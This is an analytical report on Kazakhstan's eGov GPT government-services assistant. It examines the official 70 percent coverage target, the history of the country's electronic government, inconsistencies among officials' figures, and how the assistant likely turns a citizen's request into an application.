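# Kazakhstan's plan to extend the eGov GPT assistant to 70 percent of requests for government services

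## Kazakhstan's electronic government and the August 2026 announcement

On 11 August 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan and its minister of artificial intelligence and digital development, reported to a government session on eGov GPT, an AI assistant that the state had launched in April. People describe what they need in ordinary language, and the assistant identifies the relevant government service and prepares the application. Madiyev said that it offered 50 of the most requested services, which accounted for about 30 percent of citizens' requests, and that this share should rise to 70 percent by the end of the year. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov, who chaired the session, ordered an increase to 150 services by the same date. The percentages include all requests for services the assistant offers, even those made without using it.

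Madiyev's figures appear in an official account of his report, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *All State Bodies of Kazakhstan Transferred to Unified QazTech Development Platform*. The order for 150 services appears in a second official account of the session, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Year of Digitalization and AI, Implementation of the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy*. Press reports include more of his remarks. According to Abuova (2026), in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push*, he wants eGov GPT to become "a universal AI assistant" for all interactions between citizens and the state. Tastanova (2026), in *Незримый ассистент* ("The Invisible Assistant"), gives his two examples of a message, one from a person who needs to register an address and one from a person whose child starts school this year. The Times of Central Asia's *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan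 Expands Into Jobs and Benefits* (2026) is a report from outside the government, but its 30 percent figure also comes from Madiyev, and there seems to be no independent count.

The plan has since changed. On 26 August the first vice minister, Rostislav Konyashkin, presented the assistant at a public event, and GOV.KZ's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT* (2026) reports that at least "another 150" services will be added by the end of the year, which would make 200 in all. In early October Madiyev told the government that 51 services were available and that the total would reach 150 by year's end, covering 80 percent of traffic, according to Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026). On 30 November Ahn (2026), in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, still put the number at about 50, which left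 the government roughly a hundred services to add in the last month of the year.

### The other orders of 11 August

eGov GPT was one item on a long agenda. The ministers of labor and justice also reported, as did a deputy minister of national economy and the heads of Otbasy Bank and the technology company BTS Digital. Bektenov's closing orders covered much more than the assistant, though several of them bear on it.

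He told government bodies to move their information systems faster onto QazTech, the common platform on which they must now build them. He told the akimats, the regional administrations, to finish converting Public Service Centers, where people apply for documents and services in person, in every region by the end of the year. The converted centers give most of their floor to self-service terminals with eGov GPT. He also ordered natural monopolies, such as water and power suppliers, to make their services digital within two months. Madiyev had complained that about 3,000 applications to connect to their networks had been waiting more than three months, when the standard is five working days.

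Bektenov also asked for a list of services that people could start to receive instantly this year, as mothers of large families already receive their benefit. The state offers or grants such proactive services based on its own data, without waiting for a request. eGov GPT saves people from searching for the right service and filling in much of the form, but they still have to ask for the service. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, the state already provides 28 social and labor services proactively, alongside 49 in electronic form. The government is pursuing both approaches and has not explained how it will divide services between them.

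Responsibility for carrying out all of these orders went to Madiyev.

### The ministry, the Year and the strategy

The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is new. In August 2025 its predecessor, the Ministry of Digital Development, Innovations and Aerospace Industry, was still in place, also led by Madiyev. A government overview from April 2026, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Поручения Президента по цифровизации* (2026) ("The President's Instructions on Digitalization"), gives the new ministry a regulatory role and also makes it the operator of the technology that the state apparatus is to use to digitalize. The ministry oversees eGov GPT, announces the target, and supplies nearly all the numbers by which an outsider could judge progress.

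President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Внедрение новых цифровых государственных услуг* ("Introduction of New Digital Public Services") describes a work program for the year with 8 strategic directions and 100 initiatives, which range from infrastructure and cybersecurity to the digitalization of industries, regions and public administration. In January, Bektenov said that advanced technology should enter every sector of the economy and that every citizen should feel the practical effect, as Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan tests AlemGPT AI platform for public services* reports. Tokayev wants Kazakhstan to become a fully digital state within three years.

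Tokayev approved the nationwide Digital Qazaqstan strategy in June 2026, with the digitalization of public services among its main directions. On 11 August the strategy still lacked an agreed action plan, and Bektenov gave the ministry one week to settle the draft with other government bodies and submit it. Konyashkin spoke at the presentation of that plan on 26 August. In October Madiyev named the goals of having 40 percent of services run on AI by 2028 and halving the time it takes to receive a service by 2029.

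### Electronic government since 2006

Kazakhstan had been putting services online for two decades before it added an assistant. A presidential decree of November 2004 set up the first state program for electronic government, and the portal eGov.kz opened on 12 April 2006. The portal began as a reference site, according to its own history, *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026). It later added electronic services, then services with online payment, and then combined services for a single life event, so parents can register a birth, apply for benefits and secure a kindergarten place in one go. The state also built supporting databases, a national authority for digital signatures and the e-government gateway, through which state databases and services exchange data. eGov GPT depends on these earlier systems because an assistant can only complete a service that already exists in electronic form.

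Use then moved to the phone. A first application, mGov, came out in 2012. Its successor, eGov Mobile, was launched on 2 October 2019, according to eGov.kz, a few months before the pandemic made online access the main way of dealing with the state. Biometric identification, which lets people prove who they are without a visit, followed in 2020. By the end of 2025 the application had more than 11.7 million users, of whom 6.4 million were active each month, according to GOV.KZ's *2025 results* (2025). Birbayeva (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rises to 16th Place in UN E-Government Development Index* that the government provided more than 51 million services through eGov in the first ten months of 2026, nearly two-thirds of them by smartphone.

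About 90 percent of Kazakhstan's more than 1,300 public services are now available online. The official figure was 91 percent at the January government meeting and 90.4 percent in the spring. The spring figures also list 95.9 percent of services as available by smartphone. This is probably a share of electronic services only, since it is higher than the share of all services available online. People can usually get a government service without leaving home, but they first need to know which one to ask for and how to fill in the application. eGov GPT is meant to help with both. The Times of Central Asia describes the same difficulty with the first wave of digitalization, which replaced office visits with online forms that citizens still had to fill in themselves.

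The Public Service Centers remain for those who need or prefer them, but visits in the first half of 2026 were 30 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, visits fell because popular services such as first registration of a vehicle, registration of residence and digital signatures had moved online. There is little reason to credit the assistant, which did not exist for the first three months of that half-year.

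The usual international measure of electronic government is the United Nations E-Government Survey, which ranks 193 states every two years by their online services, their telecommunications infrastructure and their people's ability to use both. Kazakhstan rose from 24th in 2024 to 16th in 2026, and its score rose from 0.9009 to 0.9363, against a world average of 0.6675. The ministry's press service announced that the country had entered the highest group for the first time. This refers to the top rating class, which holds 21 countries. Kazakhstan was already in the UN's broader "very high" group in 2024.

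The ranking is evidence about the system as a whole, but rather weak evidence about the assistant. One of the largest gains Birbayeva lists was in mobile connectivity and internet access, where Kazakhstan rose from 41st place to 13th. Digital literacy also rose. Ahn argues that a high rank cannot show whether a request typed in Kazakh at a terminal in Shymkent leads to the right service on the first try. That seems correct, because the index scores countries, and a country can do well on it with a good assistant, a poor one or none.

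### From eGov AI to eGov GPT

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. For example, a language model alone can explain how to register an address, while an agent can also fill in the application and submit it.

On 1 February 2024 Bagdat Mussin, then the minister of digital development, told the Digital Almaty forum that work had started on bringing AI into eGov. Ratel.kz's *Kazakhstan starts development of ChatGPT analog* (2024) describes a planned conversational system through which citizens, non-residents and businesses could communicate with state bodies around the clock. Nazarbayev University in Astana was to help build it, and the ministry was also working on a language model for Kazakh. A few days later, Nazarbayev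 University's *Kazakhstan Plans to Introduce Artificial Intelligence into Government Services* (2024) called the project Egov AI.

The assistant reached the public in August 2025, when an update of eGov Mobile added an eGov AI button beside the search bar. According to eGov.kz's *New version of the eGov Mobile application is now available* (2025), users could ask a question in a chat, and the assistant would explain the steps in plain language and, where needed, open the relevant section or service. Users still had to apply for the service themselves.

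A second version ran outside the state's own systems. *Национальная Платформа ИИ* ("National AI Platform"), a set of official slides shown at an International Telecommunication Union webinar in December 2025, includes a custom agent built into GPT to help a wide audience with public services. An undated notice from Astana Hub, the national technology park, lists ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, as one place where people could use such assistants. The slides connect this version with an effort to end the monopoly on providing government services, which presumably means letting people reach them through private channels too. Both versions were part of a plan for 50 AI agents across government by the end of 2026, including advisers on tax and consular questions.

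In January 2026, Madiyev told a government meeting that his ministry had developed and was already testing AlemGPT, a multi-agent platform in which several agents share the work, each with its own task. According to Tengrinews' *All public services to be moved to AlemGPT in Kazakhstan*, the platform was to handle a service from the first request to the final result in one place, and a slide at the meeting suggested that a chat would replace the menus of the eGov website. AlemGPT would therefore carry out services as well as answer questions about them.

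In April, officials still treated AlemGPT and eGov AI as separate systems. At a forum in Shymkent, Vice-Minister Dmitry Mun presented AlemGPT as the leading project among the 50 agents and gave the example of a parent who asks aloud to move a child to another school. The agent would select the options, fetch the data and ask the parent to confirm by biometrics. Mun spoke separately of the AI consultant already in use in eGov Mobile, which people had consulted more than two million times, according to El.kz's *How 50 AI agents to transform the lives of Kazakhstanis by 2027* (2026). On 13 April, the portal's anniversary article also listed the two by name, with AlemGPT still in testing. The distinction is less clear in the government overview from the same month, which describes eGov AI as a multi-agent assistant that prepares documents.

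The government then launched eGov GPT in April. The official accounts from August do not give the day and do not mention AlemGPT.

It is unclear whether eGov GPT is AlemGPT under another name. No official source announces a renaming, but several details suggest one. Both are described as chat assistants meant to carry a request through to its result. In April, eGov.kz stated the goal of making AlemGPT a full assistant across all public services, which is close to the goal Madiyev stated for eGov GPT in August. The Times of Central Asia also describes eGov GPT as the system the government had been testing earlier in the year. If the two are the same, the launch was probably in the second half of April, after the anniversary article.

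The older name survived, which suggests that this was not a simple renaming. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, visited Astana on 23 October 2026, his hosts showed him a self-service center built around an AI assistant. The ministry's report on the visit, GOV.KZ's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026), calls that assistant "alem.gpt", but earlier the same month Madiyev had said that the terminals in such centers run eGov GPT. AlemGPT may be the underlying platform and eGov GPT the service that citizens see, or the ministry may be using the names loosely. The first reading fits the record slightly better, but it is a guess. Statements about AlemGPT from before the launch, such as Mun's example of the school transfer, are therefore evidence of what the ministry intended but cannot by themselves establish what eGov GPT does.

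## What the 70 percent target counts

Madiyev's 70 percent is a target for coverage, meaning the share of all government service requests that are for services eGov GPT offers. If a million people a year register an address, all million requests count toward coverage once the ministry connects address registration to eGov GPT, even if nobody opens the chat.

The official English account is less clear than the Russian about what the 70 percent measures. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website gives 30 percent as a share of citizens' applications, then mentions a plan to raise "the coverage" to 70 percent, which could mean a share of all services. In Tastanova's Russian version, the 50 services make up about 30 percent of all citizens' requests, and the government plans to raise "this figure" to 70 percent. Abuova also writes of services that account for 70 percent of citizen requests.

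The number of services supports the same conclusion. Kazakhstan has more than 1,300 public services, so 70 percent of them would be more than 900. Bektenov ordered 150, or less than 12 percent. The 50 services available in August were about 4 percent.

Kazakh officials use both kinds of percentage, sometimes in the same speech, so the two are easy to confuse. In the Government of Kazakhstan's *Innovations in public services*, Madiyev says that 92 percent of all services are available online and that 91 percent of the 341 million services delivered in 2024 were electronic. The first figure counts a rare permit and a common certificate equally, while the second weights each service by its use. The two measures are close for online services, but for eGov GPT the first is about 4 percent and the second about 30 percent. Neither measures uptake, which was still very low in August. People had used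 the assistant about 150,000 times since April, while the state delivers hundreds of millions of services a year.

The total number of services is a little uncertain. The legal list is the Register of Public Services, which the ministry's predecessor approved on 31 January 2020, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Report on activities related to the provision of public services for 2025* (2026). An earlier version held 740 services in July 2019, a vice minister told a press conference (Government of Kazakhstan, 2019). Officials now speak of more than 1,300, but no exact current total seems to be public. Some of the growth may come from counting variants of one service separately.

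The list also keeps changing. Ak Zhaiyk's *С 5 декабря в Казахстане меняют перечень госуслуг для граждан и бизнеса* (2026) ("From 5 December Kazakhstan Changes the List of Public Services for Citizens and Business") describes amendments that Madiyev ordered on 18 November, most of which take effect on 5 December. The new services include a child's health passport, a medical certificate for travel abroad and a veterinary passport for apiaries. The newspaper warns that a service may not be available through eGov as soon as it enters the register. Additions like the apiary passport raise the number of services but hardly affect coverage, since few people will ask for them.

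### The arithmetic of 50 and 150 services

If 50 services account for 30 percent of requests, each accounts for 0.6 percent on average. To reach 70 percent with another hundred services, each new one must add 0.4 percentage points on average. Madiyev called the first 50 the most in-demand services. If they are, no other service can receive more requests than the least requested of those 50, which makes such a gentle decline more surprising than it would be if the ministry had picked them at random.

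If the first 50 services really are the most requested, each must have at least as large a share of requests as any service added later. The next hundred average 0.4 percentage points each, so at least one of them has 0.4 or more, and each of the first 50 must too. That accounts for 20 of the 30 points the first 50 hold, leaving only 10 for any differences among them. Even if the ten busiest services took all 10, they would together receive only 14 percent of requests.

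The more than 1,150 services after the first 150 would have to share the remaining 30 percent of requests, at less than 0.03 percentage points each on average. This would also be odd, because demand would stay almost level across 150 services and then fall to about a fifteenth of that level.

Real demand is unlikely to look like this. The state delivered more than 292.5 million services in 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Итоги работы за 2025 год* ("Results of Work for 2025"). If Madiyev's percentages refer to that total, 0.4 points is about 1.2 million requests a year. A hundred further services would then need to average that many requests each, in a country of about 20 million people.

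Most of the services with published counts account for a small share of the 292.5 million deliveries in a year. The online service for enrolling children in first grade had processed more than 365,000 applications by August, or about 0.12 percent of that total, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website. eGov.kz's *Over 3 million public services delivered to Kazakhstani citizens via eLicense.kz portal* (2025) reports that the state's licensing portal issued just over 3 million licenses and permits in 2025, so many kinds of permit together made up about 1 percent. The State Property and Privatization Committee's *Analytical report* (2026) lists two services that provide information from the register of state property, with 19,516 deliveries between them by 1 June. These are only a few examples, but since many services are this small, others must be very large to reach the total.

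A made-up example shows how much the shape of demand matters. Take 1,000 services and let demand be proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most requested service gets half as many requests as the first and the tenth gets a tenth as many. This pattern is common where people choose among many items, but nobody has published the real distribution for Kazakhstan, and the example is only an illustration. The share of the top *n* services is then

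(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000).

The divisor is about 7.49. The sum for the top 50 services is about 4.50, or 60 percent of all requests, and the sum for the top 150 is about 5.59, or 75 percent. In this example, the 50 most requested services account for twice the share Madiyev reported, and the next hundred add only 15 percentage points, while the plan requires an increase of 40.

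This suggests that the first 50 services were not the 50 most requested, though they may have been close. In the same example, the 50 services ranked just below the five busiest cover 31 percent of requests, almost exactly the official figure. The ministry may have started with popular services that were easy to connect and left a few very busy ones for later. This is a guess, but it would explain how 50 services in demand could cover such a small share of requests.

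If it is right, the number of connected services is a poor guide to coverage. In the example, connecting the five missing services would raise coverage from 31 to 61 percent, and the other 95 would then add about 13 points. But if the ministry added a hundred less popular services and not those five, 150 services would cover only about 45 percent of requests. The ministry would have carried out Bektenov's order in full and still missed Madiyev's 70 percent target by about 25 points. A table of the connected services with a year's requests for each would settle the question, but the ministry seems not to have published one.

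### Ten services with 80 percent of traffic

Konyashkin described demand very differently on 26 August. The Astana Times, an English-language newspaper, quotes him as saying, "We have been actively working on the top 10 government services," and putting their share at 79 to 80 percent of "all traffic from our citizens."

If he and Madiyev were counting the same requests, Madiyev's description of the 50 services cannot be right. The top ten services would account for at least 79 percent of requests, leaving at most 21 percent for all the others. If the 50 services account for only 30 percent, they must exclude some of the top ten, and the excluded services must account for about half of all requests. The ministry could then pass 70 percent by connecting only those excluded services, and would hardly need a hundred more.

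The two men may have been counting different things. Kazakhstan publishes at least three totals that such a percentage could be based on, and they differ greatly in size.

| Possible base | Total | 30 percent | 70 percent | 0.4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services delivered, 2025 | 292.5 million | 88 million | 205 million | 1.2 million |
| Services received online, 2025 | 51.5 million | 15 million | 36 million | 206,000 |
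| Services in the centers' self-service zones, 2024 | 8 million | 2.4 million | 5.6 million | 32,000 |

The online figure comes from GOV.KZ and seems to cover mainly the eGov portal and its mobile application. It is much smaller than the number of electronic deliveries, which the Government of Kazakhstan puts at about 275 million, or 94 percent of all deliveries. The other electronic deliveries presumably pass through other systems, such as those of individual ministries and banks. The total for all deliveries may also include proactive services, which people receive without sending a request. If so, a share of "requests" could differ from a share of deliveries regardless of which channels people use.

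If Konyashkin meant online requests and Madiyev meant all deliveries, their figures are compatible, but only just. Ten services with 80 percent of the 51.5 million online requests would have about 41 million, or 14 percent of the 292.5 million deliveries. That is also the most that the ten busiest services could have if the first 50 were the most requested. The figures would then fit only if every service from the 11th to the 150th had the same share, 0.4 percent, and nobody requested the top ten through any other channel. They fit much more easily if the first 50 services are not the most requested.

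He may also have been talking about Public Service Centers. In the article, his remark directly follows the news that visits to the centers had fallen by 30 percent, which the ministry attributes to a handful of popular services moving online. Ten services could easily account for 80 percent of visits while making up a small part of all the services the state delivers. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Modern solutions to improve public service delivery quality introduced in Kazakhstan* (2025) counts just over 8 million services in the centers' self-service zones in 2024, about 2 percent of that year's deliveries. Counter staff handled others, so the centers' full share was larger. The 8 million was also 45.7 percent below the 2023 figure because people had moved to banking applications, eGov and the state call center, so a target based on the centers would cover a shrinking number of requests.

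This seems the most likely way to reconcile the two officials' statements, but the evidence for it is weak. The journalist chose the order of the quotations, and "all traffic from our citizens" is an odd way to describe visits to an office.

A smaller complication is that officials use the Russian word in Madiyev's statement, *обращения*, for letters and complaints to state bodies as well as requests for services. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website uses it for the 5.5 million messages a year, some of which a different AI assistant processes. Madiyev almost certainly did not mean those, since he was describing particular services' shares of the total, but the word alone does not show which total he used.

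A different base can therefore explain why Konyashkin's ten services have a larger share than Madiyev's 50. But if Madiyev used the same base for both of his own figures, it does not explain why the 50 most requested services would have only 30 percent of requests when the next hundred have 40 percent. The base also affects how hard the target looks. If it is online requests, an average new service needs about 206,000 requests a year, which first-grade enrollment would reach. If it is all deliveries, an average new service needs nearly six times as many.

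### From August to December

The officials have also given different numbers of services. The table sets out the public statements in order.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Services available | Plan for the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Madiyev | 50, with about 30 percent of requests | 70 percent of requests |
| 11 August | Bektenov | | 150 services |
| 26 August | Konyashkin, in a newspaper's paraphrase | 50 | At least another 150 services |
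| 6 October | Madiyev | 51 | 150 services, with 80 percent of traffic |
| 30 November | Ahn | About 50 | 150 services |

The "another 150" of 26 August is probably a slip. The phrase appears outside quotation marks in the article in The Astana Times, which GOV.KZ then copied. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website, Bektenov ordered an increase *to* 150, and Madiyev used the figure 150 again in October. The difference may not matter much for coverage. In the example with 1,000 services, going from the top 150 to the top 200 adds less than four percentage points, because the extra services are requested less often.

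Madiyev's October statement also raised the percentage from 70 to 80, and Astana TV quotes him as calling the 150 services the most in-demand. He did not explain the increase or give an updated share for the 51 services then available. The government may have chosen a better set of services or calculated the percentage from a different total. The 80 percent may also be Konyashkin's figure for ten services, which someone later attached to 150. If both figures use the same total, ten services and 150 services can each account for 80 percent of requests only if the other 140 attract almost none.

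The October figure is believable by itself, since one would expect demand to be skewed this way, and it is close to the 75 percent in the example. But it is much harder to reconcile with the August figure for the first 50 services. If the top 150 services account for 80 percent of demand, the top 50 must account for at least a third of that, or about 27 percent, and their share is that low only if all 150 are equally popular. Madiyev's 30 percent is barely above this minimum. With 1,300 services and demand proportional to 1/rank^1.1, which falls slightly faster than in the example, the top 150 account for 79 percent and the top 50 for 67 percent. The October statement therefore strengthens the suspicion that the assistant lacked some of the busiest services in August.

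In the eight weeks to 6 October, the ministry added one service. That left 99 to add in the remaining twelve weeks of the year, or about eight a week. At the same government session, Bektenov told the ministry to speed up its work, according to Nomad's *В Правительстве рассмотрели исполнение поручений Президента по реализации мероприятий стратегии Digital Qazaqstan* (2026) ("The Government Reviewed the Execution of the President's Instructions on the Digital Qazaqstan Strategy"). His remark was about public services in general, so it does not show that he thought eGov GPT was behind schedule.

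Ahn's late November count of "about 50 services" comes from an opinion article about language tests and may simply repeat the October number. The ministry could have connected more services by then without his knowing. But there seems to be no later official count, and a government that announced its fiftieth service so widely would probably have announced its hundredth.

If the number of connected services is still about 50 on 5 December, the ministry will have to connect nearly four a day, weekends included, to reach 150 by the end of the month. It may be able to release many at once, so the number could still jump in December after a slow autumn. The assistant could also reach 70 percent of requests before it covers 150 services. In the example with 1,000 services, the 106 most requested are enough.

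## How the assistant turns a message into an application

Coverage does not depend on how well the assistant handles a request. Tastanova reports that Madiyev gave two examples of a request, "мне нужна прописка" ("I need to register my address") and "my child starts school this year", and said that eGov GPT would carry such requests through to a result.

Neither the ministry nor the press seems to have published a walk-through of a real request. Information about the steps between message and application comes from officials' remarks, many of them made about AlemGPT before the launch, and from the instructions for eGov Mobile. Where these sources leave gaps, the usual design of AI agents allows a reasonable guess.

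It is not clear how much of an application the assistant completes itself. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website describes it as "independently selecting and processing" services. According to a government description that The Times of Central Asia cites, the assistant identifies the service and helps the person complete it online. NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*, a product page from the state company that builds such assistants, lists only an "E-Gov AI" that routes people to the right service, but that page probably describes the earlier assistant because it uses that assistant's name. Konyashkin said in August that people could already obtain 50 services in the chat, so the assistant should be able to complete at least some requests.

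The table gives the likely sequence. The order can vary, since someone using eGov Mobile has usually logged in before typing anything.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Typed or spoken words | Text for the language model | Ahn, on the terminals |
| Recognition | The text and a list of services | One service, or a few to choose from | Officials on eGov GPT; the list is a guess |
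| Follow-up questions | Gaps in the message | The person's answers | Plans for AlemGPT |
| Identification | Digital signature, password or biometrics | A confirmed identity | Instructions for eGov Mobile |
| Data retrieval | The person's identity | Records from state databases | Marabai, on AlemGPT |
| Preparation | Service, answers and records | A draft application | Officials on eGov GPT |
| Confirmation | The draft | Consent or a signature | Mun, on AlemGPT |
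| Submission | The confirmed application | A case in the responsible body's system | Mostly a guess |
| Result | A database reply or a decision | A certificate, a changed record, a document or a refusal | Officials, in general terms |

### Finding the right service

People can type or speak to the assistant in Kazakh or Russian, according to Ahn. A program probably converts speech to text. If it transcribes a street name incorrectly, the error can end up in the application even if every later step works.

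Officials stress recognition more than any other step, and Madiyev's first example shows why it is useful. Many people still use *прописка*, the Soviet-era word for residence registration, although the official service has a different name. A language model can easily match the word to the service, but distinguishing two needs that people express in the same words is harder. Someone who needs a *прописка* may have just moved, or may have registered years ago and now want a certificate to show an employer. The message about school is also ambiguous. The sender most likely wants to enroll a child in first grade, but a family that has just changed cities may want a transfer, which is a separate service.

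The developers probably gave the model a list of the connected services, with a description of each, and told it to pick the best match. The risk is that it will pick a service even when none fits. According to Madiyev, about 70 percent of citizens' requests in August were for services the assistant did not offer. If people brought it all their requests, it should usually reply that it can't help and direct them to the place that can. If it instead proposed the nearest of its 50 services, it might produce a valid application for the wrong service. No official has explained what eGov GPT does when it doesn't offer the requested service.

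One safeguard is to let the person choose the service. El.kz's *AI for public services* (2026) describes a January plan for AlemGPT to analyze the person's situation and offer suitable options. This lets people catch a mistake, but it also requires them to know how the options differ, which the assistant was supposed to make unnecessary. It would make sense to offer a choice only when two services fit the request about equally well.

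### Questions, identity and data

Neither of Madiyev's messages contains enough information to fill in an application. The first lacks the new address, and the second lacks the child's name and the school. According to the same January plan, AlemGPT would help people fill in the required data and check that they were doing it correctly. That implies AlemGPT would ask follow-up questions, but there seems to be no public example of one.

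The assistant could miss a condition of eligibility when it turns a message into an application. A form asks everyone the same questions, while a conversation is shorter because it skips those that seem irrelevant, and it may skip one that matters. For instance, a tenant may need the owner's consent to register at an address. If the assistant never asks who owns the apartment, it can prepare an application that the state will reject. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the form's required fields behind the chat, where ordinary software blocks the application until each field has a value. This prevents blank fields, but a wrong answer can still get through.

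The person must also prove who they are. gov.kz's *eGov mobile app* explains that people log in with a digital signature or a one-time password. They can link the signature once to a four-digit PIN and to the phone's face or fingerprint recognition, and then don't need to enter the signature's password again. The ministry does not seem to have described how identification works when someone opens eGov GPT at a terminal. On either a phone or a terminal, identifying the person does not establish whether they may act for someone else. The state can check the child's birth record to confirm that an applicant is a parent, but a grandmother's authority to enroll the child is harder to confirm.

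Once the assistant has identified the user, it can look up the data the state already holds about them. Marabai (2026), in *This country's AI-driven government overhaul is starting to pay off*, an article that Euronews published with a partner, describes AlemGPT as reading relevant personal and family data across several government systems. For the message about school, this could spare the parent several questions. The state has records of children's ages, and Madiyev has said that eGov Mobile already sends school enrollment notices, according to the Government of Kazakhstan. A parent with only one child of the right age should not have to say which child the message is about.

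The records may be incomplete or out of date. Officials told Marabai that the state had digitized 57 percent of its data, so for some services the assistant will have to ask for facts that an office holds only on paper. eGov.kz's *FAQ* says that eGov Mobile takes users' data from the state database of individuals, and that people can replace an old photo there only by getting a new identity card. An assistant that draws on the same database would also copy its outdated entries.

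Address registration is an extreme case, because people request it when the recorded address is wrong. An outdated address can also affect the school request. Suppose a family moves in the summer and asks about school before registering the new address. The assistant finds the old address, and if schools give priority to children who live nearby, it may propose a school across town. Each request would look correct on its own, so the assistant would have to ask whether the family still lives at the recorded address to avoid the error.

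### From the draft to the result

In most AI agents, the language model produces a short structured record, for example "service: residence registration; new address: …", and ordinary software enters these values into the form. The software can copy an identity number from the database, which is safer than having the model retype it. If eGov GPT works this way, errors in the draft will mostly come from the earlier steps.

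The person then has to approve the draft. In Mun's example of the school transfer, reported by El.kz, the parent does this with biometrics. This is the applicant's last chance to catch an error, and small error rates add up over several steps. If six earlier steps each went right 95 percent of the time, and nobody corrected the mistakes, only about 74 percent of drafts would be right (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). The 95 percent is invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not.

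Confirmation works only if people understand what they are confirming. Someone who asked for a *прописка* may see a draft full of official terms, and the PIN or face scan that approves it may be the same one that opened the app. Reusing it is convenient but makes it easy to approve an application without reading it. A plain summary would help, such as "You are asking to move your registration from this address to that one." Officials have not described what eGov GPT shows at the confirmation step.

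After the user confirms it, the application presumably enters the same system as one from the eGov portal. Madiyev said that the first-grade enrollment service was in its second month without a failure after moving to QazTech. If the assistant submits applications to that service, this is encouraging for the submission step, but it does not show whether parents reached the right service or understood the draft. Submission can also fail without the parent being told, and if the connection breaks before a receipt appears, the parent may not know whether to apply again.

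Abuova writes that the assistant also "provides the result". For a certificate, that could mean a file in the chat, but people have to collect an identity card. The new offices are to have parcel lockers that people can use even on weekends. According to gov4c.kz, the website of the state corporation that runs the Public Service Centers, people must choose the locker when they apply. The assistant therefore needs to ask about delivery too, or some people will have to come back during office hours.

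The only published count of completed requests is fairly low. GOV.KZ reports that the state had delivered more than 20,000 services through the chat by the time of an earlier, undated announcement. That is about 13 percent of the 150,000 uses that Madiyev reported on 11 August. The number of uses is therefore clearly a poor measure of completion, although the dates may not match and the remaining uses were not all failures, since some people surely only wanted to ask a question.

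When the assistant cannot finish a request, it should pass the person to a human. In the digital service centers, visitors who get stuck can ask a consultant in the expert and training zones. Ahn proposes that testers record whether the assistant sends visitors to a consultant when it should, for instance when someone asks in a mixture of Kazakh and Russian how to replace a lost identity card. People using the assistant on a phone can call the state corporation's helpline, 1414, and the corporation sends staff to people who cannot visit a center. But there is no sign that eGov GPT can transfer a conversation to either, so a person who calls may have to explain everything again. A handover can also start only if the assistant detects a problem or the person notices one. If the assistant chooses the wrong service without indicating any doubt, the error may go unnoticed until the application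 is refused.

### What the ministry means by "multi-agent"

The term suggests that several agents share the work, but El.kz's *AlemGPT and national language models* (2026) does not name them or explain how they divide it. The article reports a written reply in which the ministry mostly describes what AlemGPT achieves. According to the ministry, the platform accompanies a citizen through all stages of a service, analyzes requests, exchanges information with government systems and processes applications automatically.

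Elsewhere the ministry uses "agent" to mean a separate tool for a particular subject. The map of 50 agents in the National AI Platform slides includes a transport consultant, a teacher's assistant, a tool that forecasts the budget and one that issues technical conditions for gas connections. Some of these only answer questions or help officials, so they would not be AI agents in the stricter sense of software that carries out steps.

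If AlemGPT follows the same pattern, one program reads the message and passes it to a specialist agent, perhaps one for residence or one for education. The system could also divide the work by stage, so that one agent chooses the service, another fetches the data and a third fills in the form. Messages that concern two subjects, such as "we have moved and my child starts school this year", can be difficult for specialists because the new address has to reach the education agent. If the work is divided by stage, a wrong choice of service is likely to affect every later step, since the later agents work from that choice. The ministry has not said which design eGov GPT uses, or whether it has several agents at all.

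### Certificates, registrations and decisions

There seems to be no public list of the 50 services, so it is impossible to count the services of each type, but examples from officials and journalists allow a rough sorting.

| Type of service | Examples | What completes the request | Sign that eGov GPT offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates and information | Criminal record certificate, check for a travel ban | Software finds a record and issues a reply | No example from officials |
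| Registrations | New address, first grade | The state checks the application and changes a record | Both of Madiyev's examples |
| Identity documents | Identity card, passport, driving license | An office makes a physical document | Planned for the terminals, perhaps without the assistant |
| Benefits and permits | Social assistance, gas connection | An official or a utility company decides | Marabai mentions social benefits, but for AlemGPT |

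Certificates are the easiest requests to handle because the state already has the record and the person has few choices to make. Results come quickly, and according to gov.kz, a travel ban check is free and takes no more than 15 minutes. Certificates also don't require a language model. An older eGov bot on Telegram already offered criminal record certificates, property information and similar services to people who had registered on the portal and linked their phones, according to eGov.kz. If most of eGov GPT's first 50 services are certificates, it has mainly made existing services easier to find. But Madiyev's examples suggest that many are registrations, which are considerably harder to handle.

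Registrations change the state's records, so a mistake stays there until someone corrects it. They can involve other parties, such as the owner of an apartment or a school with more applicants than places. But the rules are mostly fixed, and software can check many of them before the applicant submits anything.

Benefits and permits are harder to handle when they depend on facts that no database contains. For targeted social assistance, the state has to assess a family's housing and living conditions, and the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's website reports that the state has used AI in 99,000 such assessments. A chat assistant cannot verify what a family tells it about the condition of their home. It may also discourage an eligible family from applying by telling them too firmly that they do not qualify. That error would be hard to detect because no official would see the case.

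Some benefits don't pose this difficulty. Mothers of large families already receive theirs instantly, and the state can look up how many children a family has. The difficulty for an assistant therefore depends mainly on whether the state's records already contain the information needed to check eligibility.

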